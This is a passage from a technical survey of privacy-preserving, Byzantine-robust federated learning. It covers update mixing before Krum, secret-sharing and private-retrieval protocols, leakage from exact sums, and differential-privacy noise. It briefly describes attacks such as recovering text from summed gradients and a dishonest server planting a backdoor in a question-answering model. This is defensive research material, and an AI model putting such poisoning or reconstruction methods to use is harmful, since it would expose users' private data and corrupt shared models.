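ByITFL and LoByITFL need a server that holds a small dataset representative of the users' data. Without such a dataset, the server has to compare the users' updates with each other, as in BREA and ByzSecAgg, and this works badly when honest users hold different kinds of data. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) presents a protocol for this case. The protocol blends each update with similar ones before applying Krum, and hides the blending from the users and the server. It protects against a curious server and against T colluding users, but not against a server that colludes with users.

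### Why honest outliers look like attackers

Krum and similar rules favour updates that resemble the majority. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half the users hold +1 and the others −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1.

This can happen without any attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest users, on data where some digits were much rarer than others. When each user had a random mix of digits, Krum and the coordinate-wise median reached about 98 per cent accuracy. When the users held different digits, Krum reached 89.9 per cent and the median 80.4 per cent, while plain averaging still reached 98.8 per cent.

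When users have unlike data, attackers can do harm without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, they all copy one honest user, so that user's data counts several times. With 5 of 25 users copying, Krum's accuracy on unlike data fell to 37.3 per cent, while plain averaging reached 92.7 per cent.

Under any aggregation rule, the error that remains after training is at least proportional to the share of Byzantine users multiplied by the spread of the honest gradients around their average.

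### Mixing updates before choosing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed averaging the updates in small random groups, called buckets, before applying a rule such as Krum. The averages are more alike than the original updates, but one Byzantine update corrupts its bucket's average.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random groups with nearest neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the N − B updates closest to it, including itself. Without mixing, Krum picks 3 from the five numbers 2, 3, 5, 9 and 40 when one user could be Byzantine. With mixing, the first four users each get 4.75, the average of 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the fifth gets 14.25, the average of 3, 5, 9 and 40. Krum now picks 4.75, which is the exact average of the honest users' numbers if the fifth user is Byzantine.

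Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on handwritten digits, with very different data across 17 users, 4 of them Byzantine. Under the worst of five attacks, Krum was 10.2 per cent accurate on its own, 36.1 per cent with buckets and 70.1 per cent with mixing.

They also proved a bound. Suppose a rule's squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. With mixing, the factor becomes at most

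8B(κ + 1)/(N − B)

This factor shrinks as the share of Byzantine users falls, as does the unavoidable error, whereas Krum's factor does not. But the new bound can be lower than the old one only if fewer than a ninth of the users are Byzantine. With 10 out of 40, it is more than twice as high as the old one, so the support for mixing in that case comes from experiments. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats mixing as one of a wider family of methods, some with tighter bounds.

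### Why mixing conflicts with privacy

The server needs the distances between updates to find each user's neighbours, and BREA and ByzSecAgg already reveal those. Mixing is harder to keep private because it requires a different sum for each user. If the server tells the users which updates to add, they learn whose data is similar. The server can also subtract one sum from another if it receives them. In the example, the sums are 19 and 57, so the server learns that the fifth user's number is 38 more than the first user's. With enough different sums, it could solve for every update.

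Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, avoids revealing even the distances. *SABLE* (Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compute a trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each weight before averaging. The privacy is computational, and the system is designed for at most 15 users. The users decrypt the result themselves, so a server that colluded with one of them could decrypt every update.

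### Sharing the updates and finding neighbours

In Egger and Bitar's protocol, each user first gives the others threshold-T Shamir shares of its update. The users check the shares with the unconditional method that ByITFL uses.

As in ByzSecAgg, the users then use their shares to compute the distance between every two updates and add noise polynomials. Here, however, all users know the noise and only the server doesn't. The server uses the distances to list each user's N − B nearest neighbours.

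### Symmetric private information retrieval

The server now needs sums over lists that the users must not see. Private information retrieval solves a similar problem. It lets someone download one file from several databases without revealing to any of them which file it is. In the symmetric version, the downloader also learns nothing about the other files.

Sun and Jafar (2016), in *The Capacity of Symmetric Private Information Retrieval*, describe a simple scheme. Suppose two databases both store the one-bit files 1, 0 and 1, and a user wants the third. The user draws one random bit per file, say 1, 1, 0, and sends them to the first database, which returns the sum, modulo 2, of the files whose random bit is 1. The user then flips the third bit and sends 1, 1, 1 to the second database, which does the same. The answers are 1 and 0, and their difference is the third file, 1. Each database sees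 only random bits, so neither can tell on its own which file the user wanted.

The first answer also reveals the sum of files 1 and 2. To prevent this, both databases add the same random bit to their answers, and the downloader doesn't know the bit. It cancels when the downloader subtracts one answer from the other. Sun and Jafar proved that symmetric retrieval is impossible if the databases share too little randomness. Wang and Skoglund (2016), in *Symmetric Private Information Retrieval For MDS Coded Distributed Storage*, found a similar threshold when each database stores only a coded piece of every file.

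When private retrieval is applied to federated learning, the server acts as the downloader, the users as the databases, and the shares as the coded pieces. Egger and Bitar adapt a scheme that tolerates colluding databases and false answers, from *Private Information Retrieval from Coded Storage Systems* (Tajeddine, Gnilke and colleagues, 2018).

A simplified version with T = 1 and arithmetic modulo 101 shows how this works. The server wants the sum of the first four of the five numbers above, so it uses the selectors 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. It hides each selector in a random line, as in Shamir's scheme, and sends each user one point on every line. User 1 might receive 11, 4, 9, 3 and 5, which reveal nothing about the selectors. Each user multiplies these values by its shares of the matching updates and adds the products. The results lie on a curve such as

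19 + 5x + 64x²

whose constant term is the sum, 2 + 3 + 5 + 9.

The users then add a random curve that they all know, say 30 + 11x + 50x². The server reconstructs 49 + 16x + 13x², even if one of the five users sends a false result. It learns only 49, because the 30 acts as a one-time pad on the sum.

### From hidden mixtures to the aggregate

The server then secret-shares the padded sum, 49, among the users. Each user subtracts 30 from its share, which turns it into a share of 19. This is the mixture, and neither the users nor the server knows its value.

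From these shares, the users compute the distances between the mixtures as before. The server applies Krum or multi-Krum and announces whose mixtures it has selected. The users add their shares of those mixtures, and the server reconstructs the total.

| Stage | Server learns | T colluding users learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the updates | Which users failed the check | Nothing about honest updates |
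| Distances between updates | Every pairwise distance | Nothing |
| Private retrieval | Padded mixtures, which look random | Selectors, which look random |
| Sharing the mixtures | Nothing | Nothing about the mixtures |
| Distances between mixtures | Every pairwise distance | Nothing |
| Final aggregation | The aggregate | Whose mixtures the server selected, and later the new model |

Unlike BREA and ByzSecAgg, this protocol can use plain Krum, because even when Krum selects a single mixture, the aggregate contains N − B updates, at least N − 2B of them honest.

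The last-but-one stage reveals nothing that the server couldn't work out from the first set of distances. All mixtures contain the same number of updates, so the difference between two of them is a combination of updates whose coefficients c add up to zero. The squared length of such a combination is

−½ Σ cᵢcⱼdᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between updates i and j. In the example, the two sums differ by 40 − 2, so their squared distance is 1,444, the same as between the first and fifth users' numbers.

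The server could therefore run Krum on the mixtures without retrieving them, and use private retrieval once, for the final aggregate. This would reduce the size of the users' answers from about N² update-lengths to N. It would also hide the selection from the users. Egger and Bitar say that hiding it would otherwise take an extra round of retrieval.

### Conditions and cost

The protocol requires

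N > max(3B, 2(T + B))

The 3B comes from the verifiable sharing, and the other term comes from Reed–Solomon decoding, as in BREA, because multiplying selectors by shares gives polynomials of degree 2T. With 40 users, 10 of them Byzantine, T can be at most 9. As with ByITFL, T has to be at least 10 in case the Byzantine users pool their shares, which requires at least 41 users.

Egger and Bitar's paper states the privacy and robustness theorem but leaves the proofs to an extended version. The theorem holds only if no user colludes with the server, because a single user who gave the server the shared randomness would let it remove the pads from all the mixtures. The guarantee is therefore weaker than those of LightSecAgg and LoByITFL, which hold even if up to T users collude with the server.

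Egger and Bitar suggest that the users obtain this randomness through a one-time use of a trusted random number generator. In the simplified version above, each entry of each mixture needs a fresh curve with 2T + 1 coefficients. For 40 users and T = 9, that is 760 update-lengths per iteration. If the generator supplied only a short seed, privacy would be computational rather than information-theoretic.

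Ignoring constant factors, each user sends dN² + N² field elements per iteration and the server receives dN² + N³. The users' dN² term comes from checking the shares, because every pair of users compares values for every update. With 40 users, this term is 1,600 times the length of an update, compared with 40 times for BREA and 64,000 times for ByITFL. With a million weights and 1,024 rounding levels, each field element takes 51 bits, so each user sends about 10 gigabytes per iteration.

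Better retrieval schemes may not help much. Sun and Zhang (2026) proved in *The Capacity of Private Information Retrieval from Coded Storage Systems* that the 2018 scheme has the best possible download rate among a certain class of linear schemes when there are many files and N − 2B is at least T(T + 1). Their result doesn't strictly apply here, because the server needs only the updates, not the random coefficients stored with them.

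### Replacing the gradient with a few slopes

Since the amount of communication is proportional to the length of the update, Egger and Bitar shorten the update with zero-order estimation. From the current model, a user moves the weights a small distance in a random direction and, separately, the same distance in the opposite direction, and measures the loss at both points. The difference in loss divided by the distance between the points approximates the slope in that direction. Multiplying the slope by the direction and by the number of weights gives an estimate of the gradient that is right on average.

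For example, suppose the gradient is (3, 4). The slope in the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5, which gives the estimate (6, 8). The slope in the direction (0.8, −0.6) is 0, which gives (0, 0). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4).

The users and the server generate the same directions from a common seed, so each user only has to share its slopes. The directions are public, so using a seed for them doesn't weaken the privacy of the slopes. For a digit classifier with 7,850 weights, sharing 64 slopes instead of the full gradient makes the shared vector about 123 times shorter. For RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, Egger and Bitar reduce the shared vector to five numbers. With 12 users, 3 of them Byzantine, each user would send roughly 360 gigabytes per iteration to share the full gradient, compared with 3 kilobytes to share five slopes.

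The distances reveal more when the vectors are short. If twelve users have five slopes each, they hold 60 numbers in total. The distances determine these numbers except for a shift and a rotation, and the aggregate fixes the shift, so only the ten unknowns of the rotation remain. The server would still learn at most five numbers per iteration about each user's gradient, but training takes thousands of iterations.

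### What mixing and slopes do to accuracy

Egger and Bitar used multi-Krum without mixing to represent BREA and ByzSecAgg, and found that mixing made training on unlike data significantly more robust. Apart from rounding, the private protocol computes the same aggregate as a server would without the privacy layer, so tests that omit this layer give a fair estimate of the protocol's accuracy.

Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, ran such tests on handwritten digits with 40 users, 10 of them Byzantine. Without attackers or defences, accuracy was 91.0 per cent. With Krum, it was:

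| Attack | Full gradient | Full gradient, mixing | 64 slopes | 64 slopes, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 75.7 | 88.6 | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Same, tailored to mixing | – | 86.9 | – | 89.9 |
| Fall of empires | 23.9 | 73.0 | 34.7 | 70.4 |
| Same, tailored to mixing | – | 50.0 | – | 56.9 |
| Sign flipping | 50.0 | 57.7 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Label flipping | 55.9 | 83.9 | 66.3 | 87.1 |

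In sign flipping, attackers reverse their gradients. The "fall of empires" and "a little is enough" attacks optimise the harmful update against the defence. Mixing helps Krum against every attack, but an attacker who knows about it can still keep accuracy down to 50 or 57 per cent. With a trimmed mean and 64 slopes, however, mixing lowered accuracy under sign flipping from 71.2 to 59.2 per cent.

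Using slopes instead of full gradients lowered accuracy only slightly here and sometimes raised it. The same was true when Egger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with 12 users, 3 of them Byzantine, using a trimmed mean and only one slope per iteration. Under the worst attack, accuracy fell from 92.9 to 91.6 per cent on sentiment analysis, from 84.3 to 76.1 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 94.7 to 87.7 on classifying questions by topic.

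Accuracy stayed about the same whether users measured 1, 2, 4 or 8 slopes per iteration, as long as the total was 20,000, so halving the slopes per iteration doubles the number of iterations needed. In the private protocol, each iteration also has overhead that doesn't depend on the length of the update, such as the distances. Measuring more slopes in fewer iterations therefore reduces the total overhead.

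The theory does not yet explain these results. The general convergence theorem of Egger and colleagues requires a number of slopes proportional to the number of weights. A second theorem, for loss functions that can't change too steeply, requires far fewer, but a run of 20,000 iterations would still need about a thousand slopes per iteration, rather than one.

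## What the exact sum reveals about one user

Every protocol so far hides the individual updates but lets the server learn their exact sum. The formal guarantee is conditioned on this sum, so it does not limit what the sum itself reveals. The remaining leakage is the mutual information between one user's update and the sum.

### A sum of Gaussian updates

Suppose each of n honest users holds an update whose entries are independent random numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The entropy of a normally distributed number with variance v is ½ log₂ v plus a constant. An entry of the sum has variance n. For someone who knows user 1's update, only the other users' contributions are uncertain, and their variance is n − 1. The difference between the two entropies is what the sum reveals about each entry of user 1's update:

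½ log₂(n / (n − 1)) bits

Colluding users subtract their own updates from the sum, so only the honest users count towards n. With 100 users and a million weights, the leak is:

| Colluding users | Honest users | Bits per entry | Bits per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.007 | 7,250 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.076 | 76,000 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.5 | 500,000 |

The secret sharing can work perfectly in all three rows. A protocol with T = 98 still meets its guarantee in the last row, but that guarantee gives the two honest users little protection. In the first row, the 7,250 bits are a tiny part of the update, but far more than is needed to answer a yes-or-no question about it.

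### A bound for real gradients

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived a similar limit for FedSGD. In one iteration, the sum reveals at most

(r/2) log(N / (N − 1)) + cr / ((N − 1)b)

about one user's update, where b is the batch size, c is a constant that depends on the gradients, and r is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. The first term is the Gaussian formula with r in place of the number of weights, so a larger model leaks more only if its gradients vary in more directions. The second term allows for gradients that are not Gaussian. It shrinks with larger batches because an average over more examples is closer to Gaussian.

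The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of users and grows in proportion to the number of iterations. If the server picks only some of the users in each iteration, each user takes part less often but is hidden among fewer others, and the two effects nearly cancel. With 1,000 users and 1,000 iterations, the total bound is about 1 per cent higher when 100 random users take part in each iteration than when all of them do.

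The assumptions are strong. All users must draw their data from the same distribution, and a linear transformation must make the gradient's entries independent. The models of gradient noise that justify the second assumption require a smooth loss function, which rules out networks with ReLU activations. When users' data differ, the sum can reveal much more about one of them. In a language model that looks up each input word in a table, only users whose text contains a rare word change that word's entries. If only one user's text contains the word, the sum reveals that user's exact values for those entries.

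Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leak by training a neural network to detect dependence between one user's update and the sum. With more than 20 users and batches of 32, one FedSGD iteration leaked under 2 per cent of the information in a batch of handwritten digits (MNIST) and under 5 per cent for CIFAR-10 photographs. With batches of 16, the figures were about 4 and 12 per cent, and with batches of 256 they were below 1 per cent. The leak grew linearly with the number of iterations. As the number of users grew, the estimated leak fell, and the quality of the images that a gradient-matching attack reconstructed from the sum fell at almost the same rate.

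A small percentage can still be a lot of information. Elkordy and colleagues put the entropy of a CIFAR-10 image at 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 holds about 45,000 bits, and 5 per cent of that is more than 2,000. The leakage estimate is also an average, so it can hide a large leak about one unusual record, and it misses any dependence that the network fails to learn.

### Telling two updates apart

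In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a server with two candidate updates can tell from the sum which one a user submitted. They call this membership inference, though the term usually means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data.

High dimension helps the server because each entry gives a little evidence, which adds up. In the Gaussian example, two random candidates with a million entries lie about 1,414 apart. The sum of the other 99 users' updates has a standard deviation of only about 10 along the line between the candidates, so the candidates are about 142 standard deviations apart.

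In the experiments, 60, 70 or 90 of 100 users took part in a single iteration. The model for ADULT, a table of personal records, had 210 weights, and the model for handwritten digits had 7,850. The server simulated 25,000 updates to estimate what the other users' contributions would look like, then searched thousands of samples for the pair easiest to distinguish. In 5,000 trials on ADULT, the test could keep both its false positive and false negative rates to about 0.5 per cent. Both rates were lower on the digits. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 made little difference.

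Ngo and colleagues show that the separation between the worst pair is at least 2√(d/n) standard deviations, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of other users. With a million weights, reducing the separation to 1 would take at least four million other users, and even then the best test would be wrong only 31 per cent of the time.

This test favours the server, which knows both candidates and chooses the pair that is easiest to tell apart. Swapping one patient's record changes an update much less than swapping the whole update. The result therefore shows that summing many updates can't hide one that the server already suspects, but not that the server can reconstruct an unknown one.

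### Recovering text from the sum

Two papers from 2026 go beyond testing candidates that the attacker already has. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, the attacker is an ordinary user who follows the protocol. Users see the sum too, since the change from one global model to the next is the averaged update. The attacker checks candidate sentences against the summed gradient, subtracts the contribution of each one it confirms, and continues with what is left. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's peeling attack works similarly on one user's gradient. The full attack works on language models with parallel residual layers, in which the two main parts of each layer process the same input. A reduced version works on the more common sequential design but recovers text with lower precision.

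The attacker in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) is a dishonest server that tries to plant a backdoor in a question-answering model. The attack requires rough information about the users' data, which the server could still extract when it saw only the summed gradients.

Neither attack links what it recovers to a particular user, unless the recovered text itself identifies its author. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) relies on this in a project among pharmaceutical companies. A company could find out that one of the others had trained on a certain sample, but it could not tell which company as long as every company took part in every iteration.

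### Comparing sums from different iterations

When the participants change between iterations, the server can compare sums to recover individual updates. Suppose the model and the data stay the same, so that the three users from the earlier examples always send 3, 5 and 2. In three iterations, a different user is absent each time, and the sums are 8 (without user 3), 5 (without user 2) and 7 (without user 1). These sums add up to 20, which counts every update twice, so the total of the three updates is 10. The server can then use the same subtraction that defeats one-round protocols, taking each sum from 10 to get the absent user's update.

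*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack of this kind by Lam and colleagues. The server sends the same model in every iteration, knows who took part, and solves for the individual updates. The attack works only if users train on the same data each time, and it fails in large phone networks, where most users take part only once. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) presents a passive version, in which the server trains normally and estimates each user's average contribution from many sums. This is enough to infer, for example, whether a user's data contains a given record. The users can't detect the attack because the server does nothing unusual.

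These attacks violate the assumption that one iteration's sum is the only output. Each iteration uses fresh masks, but the updates being summed are related across iterations. The bound by Elkordy and colleagues does not apply either, because it treats the other users' updates as new noise in each iteration, whereas here the same noise recurs and cancels.

One defence is to have the same users take part every time, or to divide them into fixed groups that always take part together, so that comparing sums isolates only whole groups. Dropouts weaken both approaches. If one of ten hospitals misses an iteration, subtracting that iteration's sum from a full one gives the missing hospital's update plus any changes in the other nine.

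### A server that sends different models

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a dishonest server can extract one user's update from a single iteration, however many users take part and without colluding users. The server sends the real model to its target and an altered model to everyone else. In the altered model, the weights of a ReLU layer are zero and its bias is negative, so the layer's output and gradient are zero for every input. If the server targets user 1, the three users' updates are 3, 0 and 0, and the sum is 3. The server can then apply any attack that works on individual updates.

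A second, stealthier attack alters only a few weights. The server sets up the target's model so the gradient for these weights is nonzero only if the batch contains something specific, such as a given record. It suppresses the same gradient entries for everyone else. The rest of the sum looks normal, but those few entries show whether the target's batch contained what the server was looking for.

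Both attacks violate the assumption that the server is honest-but-curious, and in particular that it has no control over the honest users' inputs. In federated learning, those inputs depend on the model the server sent. The version of Google's protocol for dishonest servers doesn't prevent these attacks, because its signed lists only ensure that everyone agrees on who is included in the sum.

Published defences mostly check the model, and *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) reviews two kinds. Consistency checks let users confirm that they all received the same model. They stop the attacks above, but they don't work in personalised or asynchronous training, where users are supposed to receive different models. They also miss attacks that send the same altered model to everyone, such as one that amplifies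 the gradients of a single class of images. Integrity checks test whether the model is genuine. Users can require a cryptographic proof that the server computed it correctly, which takes a lot of computation, or look for suspicious weights, which fails if they receive only part of the model.

### Releasing only entries with enough contributors

Suimon and colleagues propose releasing an entry of the sum only if at least t honest users sent a nonzero value there. This defence does not examine the model. In the example above, the server would get nothing, because only user 1's entries are nonzero.

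The protocol extends Flamingo, in which a small committee of users helps the server to remove masks:

1. Each user adds an extra mask for every committee member, but only to the nonzero entries of its update. It also sends a list of the positions of those entries.
2. The server forwards the lists to the committee, which counts the contributors to each entry.
3. For entries with enough contributors, each committee member returns the total of its extra masks. It withholds the rest.

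If the server invents contributors, the committee returns a total that includes masks nobody added, and the entry stays garbled. Colluding users could falsely claim to have contributed, so the committee raises its threshold by the largest number of users that might collude.

With 256 users, updates of 5 million entries and protection for a tenth of them, the extra work took 1.6 seconds for users and 6 seconds for the server. Users' traffic rose by 21 per cent. Accuracy falls because the server can't update entries that too few users change. On handwritten digits with 100 users, it fell by at most about 1 percentage point when users had similar data, and by up to 5 points when each user had only two of the ten digits and t was 20 or 30.

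Under the rule, the sum still leaks some information: in the Gaussian model, an entry with 30 contributors reveals about 0.024 bits about each of them. The rule also counts nonzero values without checking whether they are unpredictable, so a server could get around it if it could make the other users send known nonzero numbers. The committee and the server see which entries of each update are nonzero, and this can reveal properties of a user's data. Suimon and colleagues leave that problem open. The extra masks come from Diffie–Hellman keys and a pseudorandom generator, so the protection is computational.

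### When other users' updates are noise enough

Differential privacy limits what an output can reveal about one record, whatever the attacker already knows. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits every membership test. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of absent records as present can detect at most 13.6 per cent of the records that are present. With ε = 10 there is practically no limit. Differential privacy can also apply to a user's whole update instead of one record. By that standard, Ngo and colleagues found that the plain sum had a δ above 0.1 even at ε = 7.

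Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, studied when the randomness in the other users' updates is enough by itself to provide differential privacy. They proved that this requires the gradient of any replacement record to be a linear combination of gradients the users already have. Otherwise, replacing a record can add a component to the sum that was impossible before, and the server can tell the two cases apart with certainty. In a model with a million parameters, the gradients of 100 users with 1,000 records each span at most 100,000 dimensions, so a new record's gradient can easily fall outside that span.

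Ordinary random batches also fail because they can produce only a finite number of different sums, while a new record's gradient could take almost any value.

Zhang and colleagues found a case where the exact sum gives differential privacy without added noise. Each user multiplies the gradients of all its records by Gaussian random weights instead of picking a batch, and this randomness must cover every direction. ε then falls as the number of users or the variance in the least random direction grows. Models with more parameters than records do not meet the requirement to cover every direction. A weaker version needs randomness only in the directions the gradients span, but checking it would require the individual gradients, which secure aggregation hides. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users have to add noise in practice.

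Elkordy and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because mutual information is an average over likely datasets, while differential privacy covers the worst case. A user with ordinary data can reasonably rely on a large number of other users to hide their contribution, but the only hospital with a certain kind of patient can't rely on that protection.

### Splitting the noise among users

Adding noise requires a limit on how much one user can change the sum, so users first clip their updates, shortening any that exceed a fixed length. In the central model, a trusted server then adds noise to the sum. In the local model, each user adds enough noise to protect their own update. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) points out that this works even if the server and every other user are malicious. However, the noise from all users accumulates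 in the sum.

Secret sharing makes a third option possible, in which each user adds some of the noise to its update before sharing it. One user's noise is too small to protect its update, but the server can recover only the sum, which contains everyone's noise. The variances of independent noise add, so if 100 users each add noise with standard deviation σ/10, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ. In the local model, where each user adds noise with standard deviation σ, it would be 10σ.

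Colluding users know their own noise and can subtract it, and dropouts never contribute theirs. If at least U users respond and T of them collude, only U − T honest parts are certain to remain, so each user has to add a variance of σ²/(U − T). This is the same difference that determines the length of the shares in LightSecAgg. For 100 users, U = 70 and T = 30, the standard deviations are:

| Each user adds | Noise in the sum if all respond | Noise left if 30 drop out and 30 others collude |
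|---|---|---|
| σ (local model) | 10σ | 6.3σ |
| 0.1σ (split among 100) | σ | 0.63σ |
| 0.16σ (split among 40) | 1.6σ | σ |

Planning for the worst case therefore makes the noise 1.6 times as large in an iteration where every user responds. The noise must also consist of whole numbers, and the field must be large enough to hold it.

Noise also limits the damage a dishonest server can do by sending users different models. Even if the other users' gradients are zero, their noise is still in the sum, and the guarantee holds for any model the server sends. Pasquini and colleagues note that their attacks work better against this defence when users collude, as expected, because colluders can subtract their own noise from the sum. If the noise is truly random and the secret sharing has perfect privacy, the (ε, δ) limit holds against unlimited computing power. With Google's protocol, it would hold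 only as long as the cryptography is unbroken.

### What the noise costs

Every iteration adds to the total privacy loss, as *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) explains for systems that release only sums. With Gaussian noise, running 100 times as many iterations under the same overall guarantee requires about 10 times as much noise in each.

Elkordy and colleagues found that stronger noise severely reduced the accuracy of a linear model on handwritten digits. With 1,000 users, accuracy was below 50 per cent at ε = 10 and above 90 per cent at ε = 5,000, a value that gives almost no privacy guarantee. Going from ε = 5,000 to ε = 5 reduced their estimate of the leak only from 0.046 to 0.034 per cent, though with two users it fell from 0.234 to 0.056 per cent.

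This experiment probably overstates how much the noise harms training with large groups. Elkordy and colleagues clipped the aggregate to length 1, not each user's update. At ε = 10, their formula gives noise with a total length of about 34 across the model's 7,850 weights, far larger than the clipped aggregate however many users contribute. If they had clipped each update to length 1 instead, the sum of 1,000 similar updates could have a length of several hundred under the same noise.

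Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of adding noise with 50 users on the same digits. In the simplest and most accurate, users compute the gradient over all their data and add equal noise in every direction. Computing on small batches was faster but less accurate. The third method adds noise only in directions where the updates are not random enough. It was more accurate than using small batches, but it requires a decomposition whose computation grows with the cube of the number of weights, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical.
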